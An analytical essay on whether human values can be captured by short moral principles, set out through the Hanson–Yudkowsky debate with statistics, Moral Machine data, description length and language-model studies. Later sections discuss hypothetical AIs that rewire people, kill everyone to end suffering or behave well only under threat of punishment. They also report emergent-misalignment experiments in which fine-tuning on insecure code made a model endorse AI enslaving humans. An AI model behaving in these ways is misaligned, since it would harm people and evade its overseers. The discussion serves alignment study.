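The principle's error can never fall below 0.04, however many judgements people collect. The two models tie when $0.04 + 2\sigma^2/n = 50\sigma^2/n$, which gives $n = 1{,}200\sigma^2$. If the noise variance rose from 1 to 10, the detailed model would need 12,000 judgements instead of 1,200 to match the principle. More noise favours simple principles, but more data can offset this, so people can't decide how simple their principles should be from the noisiness of moral intuitions without also knowing how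 many independent intuitions they have.

Hanson said much the same in reply to Yudkowsky. He imagined a billion data points so noisy that they were worth only a thousand clear ones. A statistician should then use a model with about a thousand parameters, or average about a million neighbours. If they were worth only ten clear ones, the right numbers would be ten parameters or a hundred million neighbours. In the notation above, a billion judgements with $\sigma^2 = 1{,}000{,}000$ give the same $\sigma^2/n$ as a thousand judgements with $\sigma^2 = 1$. That is just short of the tie, so the two-parameter principle would narrowly win, with 0.042 against 0.050.

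This reply concedes a lot, because a moral theory with a thousand parameters is nothing like the one in *Minimal Morality*. Hanson's original conclusion requires all of humanity's moral intuitions together to be worth closer to ten clear data points, and he did not estimate how many they are worth. Yudkowsky also conceded that he would fit a straight line to twenty points that mostly looked like one, and that nonparametric methods are for when there is a lot of data and the pattern is hard to write down. He also thought that statisticians would call a generic curve with a thousand parameters nonparametric anyway. By this stage the two hardly disagreed about accuracy.

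Hanson also liked short models because people can state them, remember them and check whether others are applying them. This matters because much of morality consists of norms that people enforce on one another. Yudkowsky answered that anyone already sending a file of fitted parameters can send ten megabytes about as easily as ten kilobytes. That is true of computers, but people in a village can't enforce a norm that takes ten megabytes to describe. A superintelligent system could easily remember the file, but the people trying to check its conduct might still prefer rules they can remember themselves.

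### Errors that everyone shares

The errors so far have been independent. Suppose the judgements also share a systematic error with a mean square of 0.09, perhaps because nearly everyone gives too little weight to people who live far away. Suppose too that the detailed model has enough parameters to express this pattern and the principle doesn't.

The detailed model now learns the error along with the truth. Its expected error rises to $0.09 + 50/n$, while the principle's stays at $0.04 + 2/n$. With 200 judgements, the expected error is 0.05 for the principle and 0.34 for the detailed model. With 10,000, it is about 0.040 and 0.095. The principle has the lower expected error for every value of $n$ because both of its terms are smaller.

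The usual check, which compares how well the models predict judgements held back from the fitting, would also mislead the researchers because those judgements contain the same shared error. Measured against them, the detailed model would appear to have no bias. The principle would appear to have a squared bias of 0.13 if the real detail it misses is unrelated to the shared error, because the check would count both the missing detail and the shared error as bias. With plenty of data, the detailed model would look better on every such test while being further from the truth.

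Hanson's case is strongest for errors that people share, because Yudkowsky's main answer, that we have enough data, no longer works. Enough data can address noise, but more judgements of the same kind don't remove a shared error. Hanson only has to show that shared errors outweigh the real detail that a short principle leaves out, not that people are wrong most of the time.

That would still take a lot to show. If the shared error had a mean square of 0.02 instead of 0.09, the detailed model would become more accurate than the principle after 2,400 judgements. The principle must also be free of the shared error, which is uncertain because Hanson drew the principle from the same human intuitions. Nobody knows the two numbers for morality, because measuring them would require a set of correct answers to compare with. So a few simple principles could be the better guide even with unlimited data,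 but the statistics give no reason to think they are.

### Cases far from any data

A superintelligence would have to decide cases unlike any that people have judged. Suppose someone asks to have ten thousand copies of her mind made in the morning and all but one deleted in the evening. The nearest cases people have judged might involve twins, amnesia or murder, and the average verdict on those would be almost no help in deciding her request.

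Participants in the LessWrong discussion noticed that there is always a nearest case, even when it is far away. Beyond the edge of the data, a nearest-neighbour estimate repeats the value it had at the edge, so a fitted line will do much better there if the true pattern is anything like a straight line. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this. He thought that predicting something unlike anything seen before requires a causal model of the underlying process, and that a statistician then needs a parametric method.

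A compact principle, like any formula fitted to familiar cases, isn't safe to apply far from them either. One commenter said parametric methods are arguably worse there, because they make strong assumptions where no data can support them. He contrasted two ways of reaching beyond the evidence. People can extend an observed trend, as they do with Moore's law about the growth of computing hardware, or work out what follows from a well-supported theory, as physicists did when they predicted black holes. If people apply "it is good for people to get what they want" to the ten thousand copies only because the principle has fitted ordinary cases, they are extending a trend.

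A well-supported theory could be about the moral truth or about the people judging. Someone who understood why people object to killing could extrapolate without any short moral principle, by asking whether that reason applies to deleting a copy that lived for ten hours.

Another commenter pointed to the Gaussian process, a nonparametric method that at least shows where its estimates are unreliable. It gives a range of plausible values at every point, and the range widens with distance from the data. This doesn't settle what to do about the copies, but a system that used the method could treat its verdict as a guess and put off irreversible actions.

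### Flexible models that prefer simple answers

In the worked example, the researchers had to choose between 2 parameters and 50 before they looked at the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that nobody has to make this choice. His running example is a polynomial with many terms, $f(x,w) = \sum_{j} w_j x^j$, and a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. The fitting procedure looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

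$$L(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The first term measures how badly the curve fits the data, and the second penalizes higher powers more heavily. If the points lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is straight, even though the polynomial could have bent many times. The curve bends only where bending improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

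Wilson compared a quadratic, an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 and a penalised one of the same degree on three problems of varying complexity, with small and large samples. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others every time. He calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can express almost any pattern but favours simple ones.

For moral judgements, this would mean starting with a strong preference for simple principles and giving it up wherever the evidence is good enough. Hanson's own 2002 method allows this, since enough independent evidence can outweigh even a strong prior for simplicity.

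The same work has changed how statisticians think about counting parameters. In the classical picture, adding parameters first reduces the error on new cases and then increases it, as the model begins to overfit. In many models, the error falls a second time if researchers keep adding parameters past the point where the model can fit every data point exactly, a pattern called double descent. Wilson reproduces it with a simple linear model and explains it roughly as follows. Once many settings fit the data perfectly, the fit alone no longer determines which one training finds. In a larger model, more of these settings describe smooth, fairly simple patterns, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

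A huge neural network can therefore behave as if it had far fewer parameters than it has, so the formula $p\sigma^2/n$ would badly overstate its variance. Wilson thinks statisticians have had the tools to understand this for decades, but Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, describe double descent as far from fully understood.

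Wilson relies on one of those older tools, a guarantee that covers any pattern $h$ a model might settle on. Statisticians accept a small chance, at most $\delta$, that the guarantee fails. Otherwise,

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on seen cases} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}.$$

Both errors are averages for the pattern $h$, $n$ is the number of cases already seen, and $\Delta$ is the range the error can take. $P(h)$ is the weight the pattern had before anyone saw the data. Simple patterns usually get more weight and so a smaller penalty, and every pattern's penalty shrinks as $n$ grows. Complicated patterns add no penalty unless the model chooses them. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. It is about predicting more human judgements of the same kind, so it gives no protection against an error those judgements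 share, or in cases like the ten thousand copies.

Preferring simple patterns also helps most when the true pattern is simple. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) compared networks with stronger and weaker preferences for simple patterns. Those with the stronger preference did much better when the true pattern was simple, but their lead shrank as the pattern became more complex.

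The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton have defended much cruder methods, arguing that rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information sometimes predict better than methods that use all of it. This fits the worked example, where the biased two-parameter principle had a fifth of the detailed model's error with 200 judgements. It is also consistent with Wilson, whose penalised polynomial is close to a simple curve when data are scarce. The practical question is how many human judgements are needed before the extra detail improves predictions.

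### Forty million decisions about driverless cars

The best evidence on moral judgements comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which visitors decided whom a driverless car should kill. It collected roughly forty million decisions from people in over two hundred countries. There were twenty types of potential victim, including girls, old women, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats.

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths analysed about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted models of increasing complexity to 80 per cent of the decisions and used the models to predict the rest.

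| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| One weight for humans, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each type of character | 73.2% |
| The same, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The most compact principle in the table does little better than chance, which would get about half of the choices right. But a modest number of weights provides most of the gain, and the network adds only about one percentage point more. With samples the size of a large laboratory experiment, the weighted models predicted better than the network, which overtook them only above about 100,000 judgements.

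In a follow-up with 15.2 million decisions, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tried to find out what the network had picked up. Its more than 3,000 parameters got 76.8 per cent of choices right, against 75.6 per cent for a model with 22. The obvious way to improve the smaller model would be to look at its worst mistakes, but in a large dataset many of those are just noise. If $y$ is what people chose, $f$ the true pattern and $g$ the model, then

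$$E\big[(y-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2,$$

so the gap between the model and the data always includes the noise. Agrawal and colleagues looked instead for the largest gaps between the smaller model and the network, because with enough data the network's predictions were closer to the true pattern than the raw choices were.

In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants chose to kill four people and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent chose to kill the humans. The network predicted 17 per cent for the first dilemma, in line with the similar ones. Ordinary noise is very unlikely to have produced the 99.4 per cent result, so something probably went wrong with that item. The similar dilemmas didn't share the problem, so smoothing could correct it.

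The researchers compared the two models and found principles that the smaller, readable one lacked. For example, participants preferred to save humans over animals even when the humans were crossing illegally. After four rounds of adding such principles, the readable model matched the network's 76.8 per cent. No model could have exceeded about 80 per cent, because roughly a fifth of individual choices went against the majority view of the same dilemma.

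The pattern in these judgements was too complicated for a single sentence, but people could write it out as a longer list of rules. Yudkowsky was right that there were enough data to support the detail, at least in this narrow setting. Hanson could reply that the study measured only how well each model predicted people's choices, and a principle can predict choices badly and still be correct.

The details make his reply harder to dismiss. Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings on new participants. When the choice was between a human and a dog, people saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans. They excused children for crossing illegally more readily when the children were alone than when they were with an adult. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a man or a large person, participants judged such pedestrians almost as if they had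 been crossing illegally, but gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt.

Many people would, on reflection, endorse making allowances for children, since a child may not understand what she is doing wrong. It's much harder to defend treating someone as more blameworthy because he is fat. Both effects appeared in the large dataset and mostly appeared again in the new experiments, so neither is just noise. If blaming fat people more is a moral error, it is a systematic one, and a detailed model counts as more accurate for reproducing it, just as it does for reproducing the allowance for children.

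### Gambles and games

Researchers have run similar comparisons on non-moral decisions such as risky choice, where people pick between two gambles with stated payoffs and odds. Machine learning predicted these choices poorly when datasets were small. Bourgin (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, blamed this mainly on the shortage of data, since human behaviour is noisy and off-the-shelf methods need enormous samples to capture it. But the amount needed seems to vary. According to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), fairly generic machine-learning models beat the psychological theories in one prediction contest after training on only 210 pairs of gambles.

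In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They scored each model by how often it picked the gamble that most people preferred. A model in which people weigh subjective values by the stated odds scored 81.4 per cent. A model in which people also distort the odds scored 82.3 per cent, and an unrestricted neural network that considered both gambles together scored 84.8 per cent.

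However, theories written by humans did better than the networks when the amount of data was typical of earlier research. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists' theories may have stayed simple because the datasets were small, and they expect theories to become more complex as data accumulate. They also built a compromise model that switches between a few classic theories depending on the gambles. This model scored 84.2 per cent and needed less data than the unrestricted network.

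The results are similar for strategic games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, recorded 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games. They scored each theory by its improvement over random guessing, as a percentage of a neural network's improvement. The Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theory solution in which each player responds perfectly to the other, scored 22 per cent. A model that allowed for limited foresight, noisy choices and dislike of risk scored 82 per cent with the same settings for every game, and 97 per cent when the settings changed with the game. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* also describes an interpretable model that combines psychological theory with neural networks and predicts well.

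The large dataset on gambles has a fault directly relevant to Hanson's case. Thomas and colleagues took networks trained on these online choices and tested them on choices made in a laboratory, then did the reverse. The networks did well on new choices from their own source and clearly worse on choices from the other. A network trained on the laboratory choices had a mean squared error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems and 0.0277 on the online ones.

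The biggest clue to the discrepancy was that online participants were more evenly split than laboratory participants when one gamble in a pair was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some online participants had guessed and others had chosen carelessly. When they added simulated guessing and carelessness to the laboratory network, its error on the online problems fell to 0.0153. This drop accounts for more than half of the discrepancy.

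Random guessing might seem to be exactly the kind of noise that averages out. It doesn't when researchers measure the share of people who choose an option, because guessers pull every share towards a half. If 95 per cent of attentive people would choose the better gamble and a fifth of all participants guess, the expected share is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86,$$

and recruiting another million participants of the same kind won't bring it back to 0.95. The networks that learned from the online choices had learned this error too, and they predicted new online choices well because of it.

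The researchers discovered the problem only because they had a second dataset, from people who had answered under different conditions. The same kind of comparison could reveal careless answers in an online moral survey. It couldn't reveal a moral error that people also make in the laboratory, and nobody has a set of non-human moral judgements to compare with the human ones.

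## What a short moral principle leaves to be interpreted

Counting parameters measures a principle's length only after someone has settled what its terms refer to. The analysis of the Moral Machine could give doctors one weight and dogs another because the game had already labelled every character. The ten-word principle "It is good for people to get what they want" comes with no such labels, so a system that acts on it has to work out which things in the world are people and which of their states are wants.

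### Description length

When Yudkowsky calls values complex, he means it in a computer scientist's sense. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) gives the standard definition. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program, output $x$. $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest such input when the computer can also consult another object $y$.

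Let $V$ be human values, written out as a complete rule for ranking outcomes, and let $M$ be a model of people. One way to produce $V$ is to produce $M$ and then run a second program that works out $V$ from it. The shortest program for $V$ can't be longer than those two together, apart from a constant $c$ for joining them:

$$K(V) \le K(M) + K(V \mid M) + c.$$

This follows from theorems collected in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $M$ takes a billion bits and that a principle of 500 bits is enough to get from $M$ to $V$. Human beings reading a moral principle already have $M$, so they will find $V$ very simple. A programmer who starts with an empty file may need the full billion bits.

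The inequality only gives an upper limit. If all value were pleasure and pleasure were easy to define, $V$ might be short even if a full model of people were enormous. So the complexity of human psychology doesn't prove that human values are complex.

The length of a principle also depends on the language it is written in. *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* gives the example of a language that can write numbers only by adding and multiplying ones. In that language 12 is simpler than 11, because $(1+1+1)\times(1+1+1+1)$ uses seven ones and the shortest expression for 11 needs eight. Computer scientists usually don't worry about this, because switching languages changes $K$ by at most the length of a translation program, which is negligible for very long objects. But human values are a single object. Hanson's principle is short in a language with "person" and "want" built in, and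 the program that translates from that language could contain the whole of $M$.

Yudkowsky's entry on the complexity of value starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. People often try to shorten such lists by arguing that one item is only a means to another, for example that freedom matters only because it makes people happy. Yudkowsky tests such arguments by imagining something powerful enough to use other means. A weak happiness maximiser might give people more freedom, but a strong one would produce more happiness by setting a large number of brains to maximum happiness. If that outcome seems terrible, freedom is not just a means to happiness.

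He also argues that we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail, because most long strings have no short description. This is true of strings picked at random. There are fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of $n-k$ bits or less, so fewer than one in $2^{k-1}$ of all $n$-bit strings can be shortened by $k$ bits. The chance that a random 1,000-byte string can be shortened by even ten bytes is less than one in $10^{23}$. But human values were not picked at random. They came out of evolution and culture, and the output of a process with a short description also has a short description, however intricate it looks.

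Yudkowsky allows that a tiny program might conceivably pick out human values by re-running evolution until something like humanity appeared. He excludes such a program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. His claim is therefore about goals that people could find in practice and safely install, which is narrower than a claim about $K(V)$.

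It also applies only to goals that programmers write in directly. Yudkowsky accepts in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* (2017) that a simple program could in principle identify a complex goal if it received the right complex inputs, such as observations of people, but he thought nobody had yet proposed a satisfactory program.

*Are magical categories relatively simple*, a 2012 LessWrong post, suggests how such a program might work. Collect a huge archive of photographs, texts and historical records, and look for a set of categories that makes the archive and the categories together as short as possible. Any good compression of human records would need the concept of a person, and once the archive has paid for that concept, a definition of "smile" can use it almost for free. The relevant quantity is then

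$$K(\text{category} \mid \text{archive}) = K(\text{archive} + \text{category}) - K(\text{archive}),$$

and complex values are no obstacle if this number is small. A commenter pointed out that the system would still have to be told which of its many categories to use. The post's author replied that a few positive and negative examples should be enough, just as a few pictures of oranges are enough for a person.

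### Applying Hanson's principle

Without a model of people, Hanson's principle gives no verdict at all, and even with one, it leaves a lot to decide.

Even the word "people" is hard to interpret. In the example of the woman who has ten thousand copies of her mind made in the morning, the principle favours deleting them in the evening if she is the only person involved. If each copy is a person who wants to go on living, nearly ten thousand wants count against deleting them. The principle gives opposite answers depending on how "person" is defined, and it doesn't include a definition. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* discusses a real case of the same kind. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whom doctors kept alive on life support. No number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would show whether switching it off was murder, because nobody there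 had ever needed to decide such a case.

It is also unclear what counts as wanting something, since people don't reliably know what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed over the photograph the man had rejected. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred it. One said he liked the woman's smile, although he had picked a solemn face.

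A system could ignore what people say and infer their wants from what they do. The usual assumption, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), is that people are "noisily rational", so they choose an option $a$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its value to them:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{U(b)}}.$$

Suppose a smoker who has tried for years to quit smokes on 95 per cent of the occasions when he could. By this formula, smoking is worth $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ units more to him than abstaining, so he wants to smoke, although he would say that he wants to stop. The paper notes that the method can fail because people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and addiction is presumably one of them. Muehlhauser and Helm give a similar example of Mary, who wants cake and also wants to stop wanting it. The principle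 "Mary should get what she wants" doesn't settle whether to give her the cake.

When wants conflict, applying the principle requires a way to weigh them, and Hanson's dropped pencils can't establish how much one person's satisfaction counts against another's. Suppose one outcome gives Ann 9 units of satisfaction and Joe 1, and another gives each of them 4. Adding the numbers favours the first outcome by 10 to 8. Multiplying them favours the second by 16 to 9. Both formulas increase with each person's satisfaction, as Hanson requires. Addition also depends on how Ann's units compare with Joe's, and there is no agreed way to compare them. If Ann's were worth half as much, the totals would be 5.5 and 6, and addition would favour the second outcome.

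Perhaps some wants shouldn't count. A reader of Caplan's post recalled Robert Nozick's argument that a man who marries doesn't violate the rights of his wife's second-favourite suitor. The suitor may have wanted to marry her more than the husband did. Most people would say his disappointment is sad but gives him no claim on her. That judgment depends on an idea of who is entitled to what, which the principle doesn't include.

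People usually settle such matters without noticing, which was Yudkowsky's second objection to Hanson in 2009. He argued that people who adopt a few simple commandments keep their other values and end up forcing them into the commandments through elaborate, error-prone rationalisations. The mother with the tutoring money could follow Hanson's principle and still do as she likes, by deciding that her wish is unusually strong or that the families across town don't really want lessons. If Yudkowsky is right, a simple principle moves the errors that worried Hanson from the statement of the morality to its application, where they are harder to see.

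One participant in that discussion said that at fourteen he had reduced his morality to "Don't hurt other people". Yudkowsky asked him what a person is and what counts as hurting. The participant replied that both words have commonly accepted definitions that cover most cases. This is a fair defence of the maxim as advice to a teenager, who already knows those definitions. The participant himself also noticed that the maxim gave no guidance when every choice would hurt somebody.

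### Hibbard's smiles

A machine could learn the missing detail from examples. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard proposed this as an alternative to laws for robots. He thought such laws were inevitably ambiguous, and imagined a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. Under his proposal, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic emotion, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them.

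Yudkowsky suggested that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that any computer can tell two pictures apart, but putting them in the right category is a different problem. Suppose the training examples contain three smiles labelled positive and some frowns, cats and boats labelled negative. Both "expression of a happy human" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these labels. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take $2^{65{,}536}$ forms, so there are $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to divide such images into positive and negative. Almost any set of examples is consistent with a vast number of these divisions.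 The learner's built-in biases determine which one it adopts, and those biases may not match ours.

He illustrated this with a story, possibly untrue, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. A neural network learned to tell photographs with tanks from those without, and it passed a test on new pictures. It then failed when the army tried it, because all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat the story as fact.

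Yudkowsky thought people underestimate this problem because they don't notice themselves adjusting their concepts to suit their purposes. Because Hibbard knew what he wanted his AI to do, he found it obvious that a molecular smiley isn't a smile. Someone sorting paintings might find it equally obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky used the term "magical categories" for simple words like "smile" when designers expect the words alone to specify all the detail.

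Hibbard had answered much of this in a message to a mailing list in June 2006. He wrote that people constantly depend on classifying things as other people do, and that they manage it well enough to understand each other. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to do the same, he argued, if it was rewarded for agreeing with people. It wouldn't match everyone on ambiguous cases, but almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human. He also pointed out that he had never proposed using a simple network like the one in the tank story.

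I think Hibbard had the better of the argument about recognition, at least where human agreement is strong.

A learner can acquire the human category if the rewards and examples are good enough. But Yudkowsky also objected that even an AI with exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile would behave well only while pleasing people was its best way to produce smiles. Once it had better tools, it could wire human faces into permanent smiles and copy those faces.

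Hibbard added conditions to his proposal as he defended it. In 2001 he had already warned against telling machines to maximise average happiness, which might reward them for the deaths of unhappy people. By 2006 he wanted the AI to count the dead as maximally unhappy, to combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to change the number of people, and to weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness. He also wanted it to model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another. Each condition prevents some terrible outcome that "make people happy" would have allowed.

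These clauses didn't solve the problem either. Hibbard admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that his AI would have modified humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but considered it moot.

### Literal genies

Muehlhauser and Helm apply the same kind of test to the best-known short principles in moral philosophy. They imagine a Golem Genie, an unstoppably powerful and perfectly literal being that will return in fifty years and enforce throughout the universe whatever moral theory it is given. They ask what it would do with each principle.

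A superintelligent system that maximises pleasure might cover the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasurable experience forever. Defining pleasure more carefully doesn't help much. Neuroscientists have found that certain "hotspots" in the brain add a pleasant gloss to sensations. If pleasure is defined as that gloss, the system could alter our brains to add as much of it as possible to lying still. If the goal is to minimise human suffering, the system can painlessly kill everyone.

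Their case against satisfying desires matters most for Hanson's formula. People's preferences are often inconsistent, so no world could satisfy them all, and one person's desires conflict with another's. The genie could avoid both difficulties by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Hanson's formula allows this, because each $u_i$ would be at its maximum. To forbid it, he would have to say that people's current wants take priority over those they would have after rewiring, and perhaps make exceptions for education and therapy, which also change what people want.

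In their view, rules work no better. A machine would try to get around a rule that was outside its goals. A rule inside its goals, such as "do not harm humans", depends on how "harm" and "humans" are defined.

These examples rely on our moral intuitions about extremely unfamiliar outcomes, which are the intuitions Hanson trusts least. A committed hedonist could accept the universe of tiny happy minds. But few people would accept everyone's death as a way to reduce suffering, and only someone who thinks human moral judgment is very unreliable would think they should.

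The genie's literalness is more questionable. Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* reports an objection by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. If programmers test an AI on harder and harder requests, from stacking blocks to discussing a line in a sonnet, it can pass only by using a great deal of context to work out what they mean. An AI that took "make people happy" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be ignoring so much context that it would have failed the early tests.

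Sotala agreed, and concluded that Muehlhauser and Helm had conflated two claims. He thought they had shown that an AI can be dangerous without being hostile, because it may not care about some of the things we care about, but not that human values are harder to teach than other concepts, since hardly any concept fits into a short sentence. He noted that programs trained on quite simple language tasks were already learning much of the structure of the world as a side effect.

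He still thought values might be somewhat harder to teach, partly because an AI, like some humans, might behave well only while people could punish it. It might also have different needs. People's enjoyment of meat limits their concern for animals, so an AI that started from human values but didn't eat could soon come to value a cow's life as much as a person's. Someone who thinks people are wrong about animals might consider that an improvement.

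### What short principles are good for

These objections only partly undermine Hanson's point that people can check and enforce short norms. If an official says public contracts should go to the lowest qualified bidder but gives one to his brother-in-law instead, anyone with the list of bids can catch him.

But this rule is easy to check because it is concrete as well as short. "Do whatever best satisfies people's wants" is just as short, but the official could use it to justify the contract by claiming that his brother-in-law wanted it very badly. The more a principle leaves to interpretation, the less its shortness helps outsiders to check on the person applying it. Hanson's argument from error favours very general principles, because they cover the most cases, while his argument from enforcement favours narrow ones, so few principles suit both.

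A general principle is still useful in argument. When a judge or a machine gives a verdict, people can ask which part of the principle supports it and whether the same reasoning would hold in another case. The answers may be rationalisations, but they sometimes contradict each other, and critics can point that out.

### Principles for language models

For most of this debate, nobody had an $M$ to attach a principle to. Large language models provide one, because learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing gives them a usable if imperfect grasp of what people mean by words like "harm" and "want". A designer can now write a one-sentence principle and see how a language model interprets it.

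*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares a list of principles against particular faults, such as expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, with a single principle that was roughly "do what's best for humanity". In constitutional AI, a language model picks whichever of two replies better fits a written principle. Its choices train a second model to score replies, and researchers use those scores to train a chatbot.

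The largest models generalised from the single principle to become harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although nothing in the principle refers to power. The longer lists still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. This is roughly what we would expect if $K(V \mid M)$ is small but not tiny. One sentence specifies most of the values the designers want because the model already associates a great deal with "best for humanity", and further sentences correct the model where its associations differ from what they had in mind.

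The experiment tested only how chatbots of 2023 answered questions, so it didn't address Muehlhauser and Helm's worry about what a very powerful system would do if it pursued the same sentence as a goal.

AI companies have since written much longer documents. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favours good judgement over strict rules and explains its reasons for most of what it asks. It doesn't define "good" or "ethical" but says it means whatever those words ordinarily mean, so it openly relies on the model's understanding of people to interpret them. It also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Its argument for such rules, which resembles Hanson's, is that they are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to talk a system out of.

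OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, relies more on an order of authority. Some rules bind the model whatever anyone tells it. Instructions from businesses that build on the model come next, followed by instructions from users, and the remaining guidelines are defaults that people can change. The model is still supposed to look for the intention behind an instruction, not just its literal wording.

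Both companies combine the two proposals. They use short rules where mistakes would be disastrous or manipulation is likely, and leave most other decisions to a learned model of what people mean and value. Neither tries to derive everything from one principle, but this doesn't refute Hanson, since a company has legal and commercial reasons for a detailed document that are unrelated to moral truth.

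### What insecure code did to a model's other behaviour

Yudkowsky thinks that the search for truth, unlike morality, has a simple core, which is roughly to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Humans evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same core later let them discover general relativity. If morality has no such core, an AI that learns in training to act well on three kinds of problem may do the wrong thing on a fourth.

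Some experiments on language models found unexpectedly broad generalisation, but towards harmful behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, which the original model never did on those questions.

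Insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause this. In a comparison group, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant wrote the same kind of code, but the trained model stayed well behaved elsewhere. So the model seems to have learned something from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern inside affected models that strongly influenced the effect and was also active on text about morally dubious characters. They restored good behaviour with further training on just a few hundred harmless examples.

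These results suggest that the models have something like a general notion of good and bad conduct that covers both careless medicine and sabotaged software. They are some evidence that moral training can spread from one kind of case to another. If a few hundred examples can switch a model from one kind of conduct to the other, the distinction between them takes little information to specify given what the model has already learned, as *Are magical categories relatively simple* suggested it might.

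The notion may be crude, however. In human writing, people who secretly sabotage others' work tend to be bad in other ways too, and a model could learn to distinguish villains from decent people without learning where decent people draw the line in hard cases. The harmful answers in these studies were mostly blatant, such as endorsing the enslavement of humanity. Rejecting that doesn't require a subtle theory of value, and a model that rejects it may still give unreliable answers about the mother's savings or the ten thousand copies. The effect was also partial, since even the model trained on insecure code answered most of the selected questions acceptably.

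### Understanding values and being moved by them

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) claimed that language models had undermined part of the older case for pessimism. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had written at length about how hard it would be to specify human values, but GPT-4 could now judge a described outcome about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Barnett took this as evidence that it is fairly easy to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, in a form people can inspect and use. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it judged.

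Yudkowsky and others replied that he had misread them. They had always expected a capable AI to understand what humans value, since that is just another fact about the world. They saw the difficulty as getting those values into the AI's own preferences. An AI could use an accurate model of human moral judgements to pursue any goal, much as a con artist uses his understanding of what his victims care about.

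The older texts partly support each side. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was "one of communication", meaning the problem of conveying the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data could fully specify. Language models have made much progress on that problem. But in the same post he described an AI that has exactly the right concept of a smile and still does something horrible with it. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie fits Barnett's reading better, because it fails by taking its instructions literally, a mistake current models rarely make.

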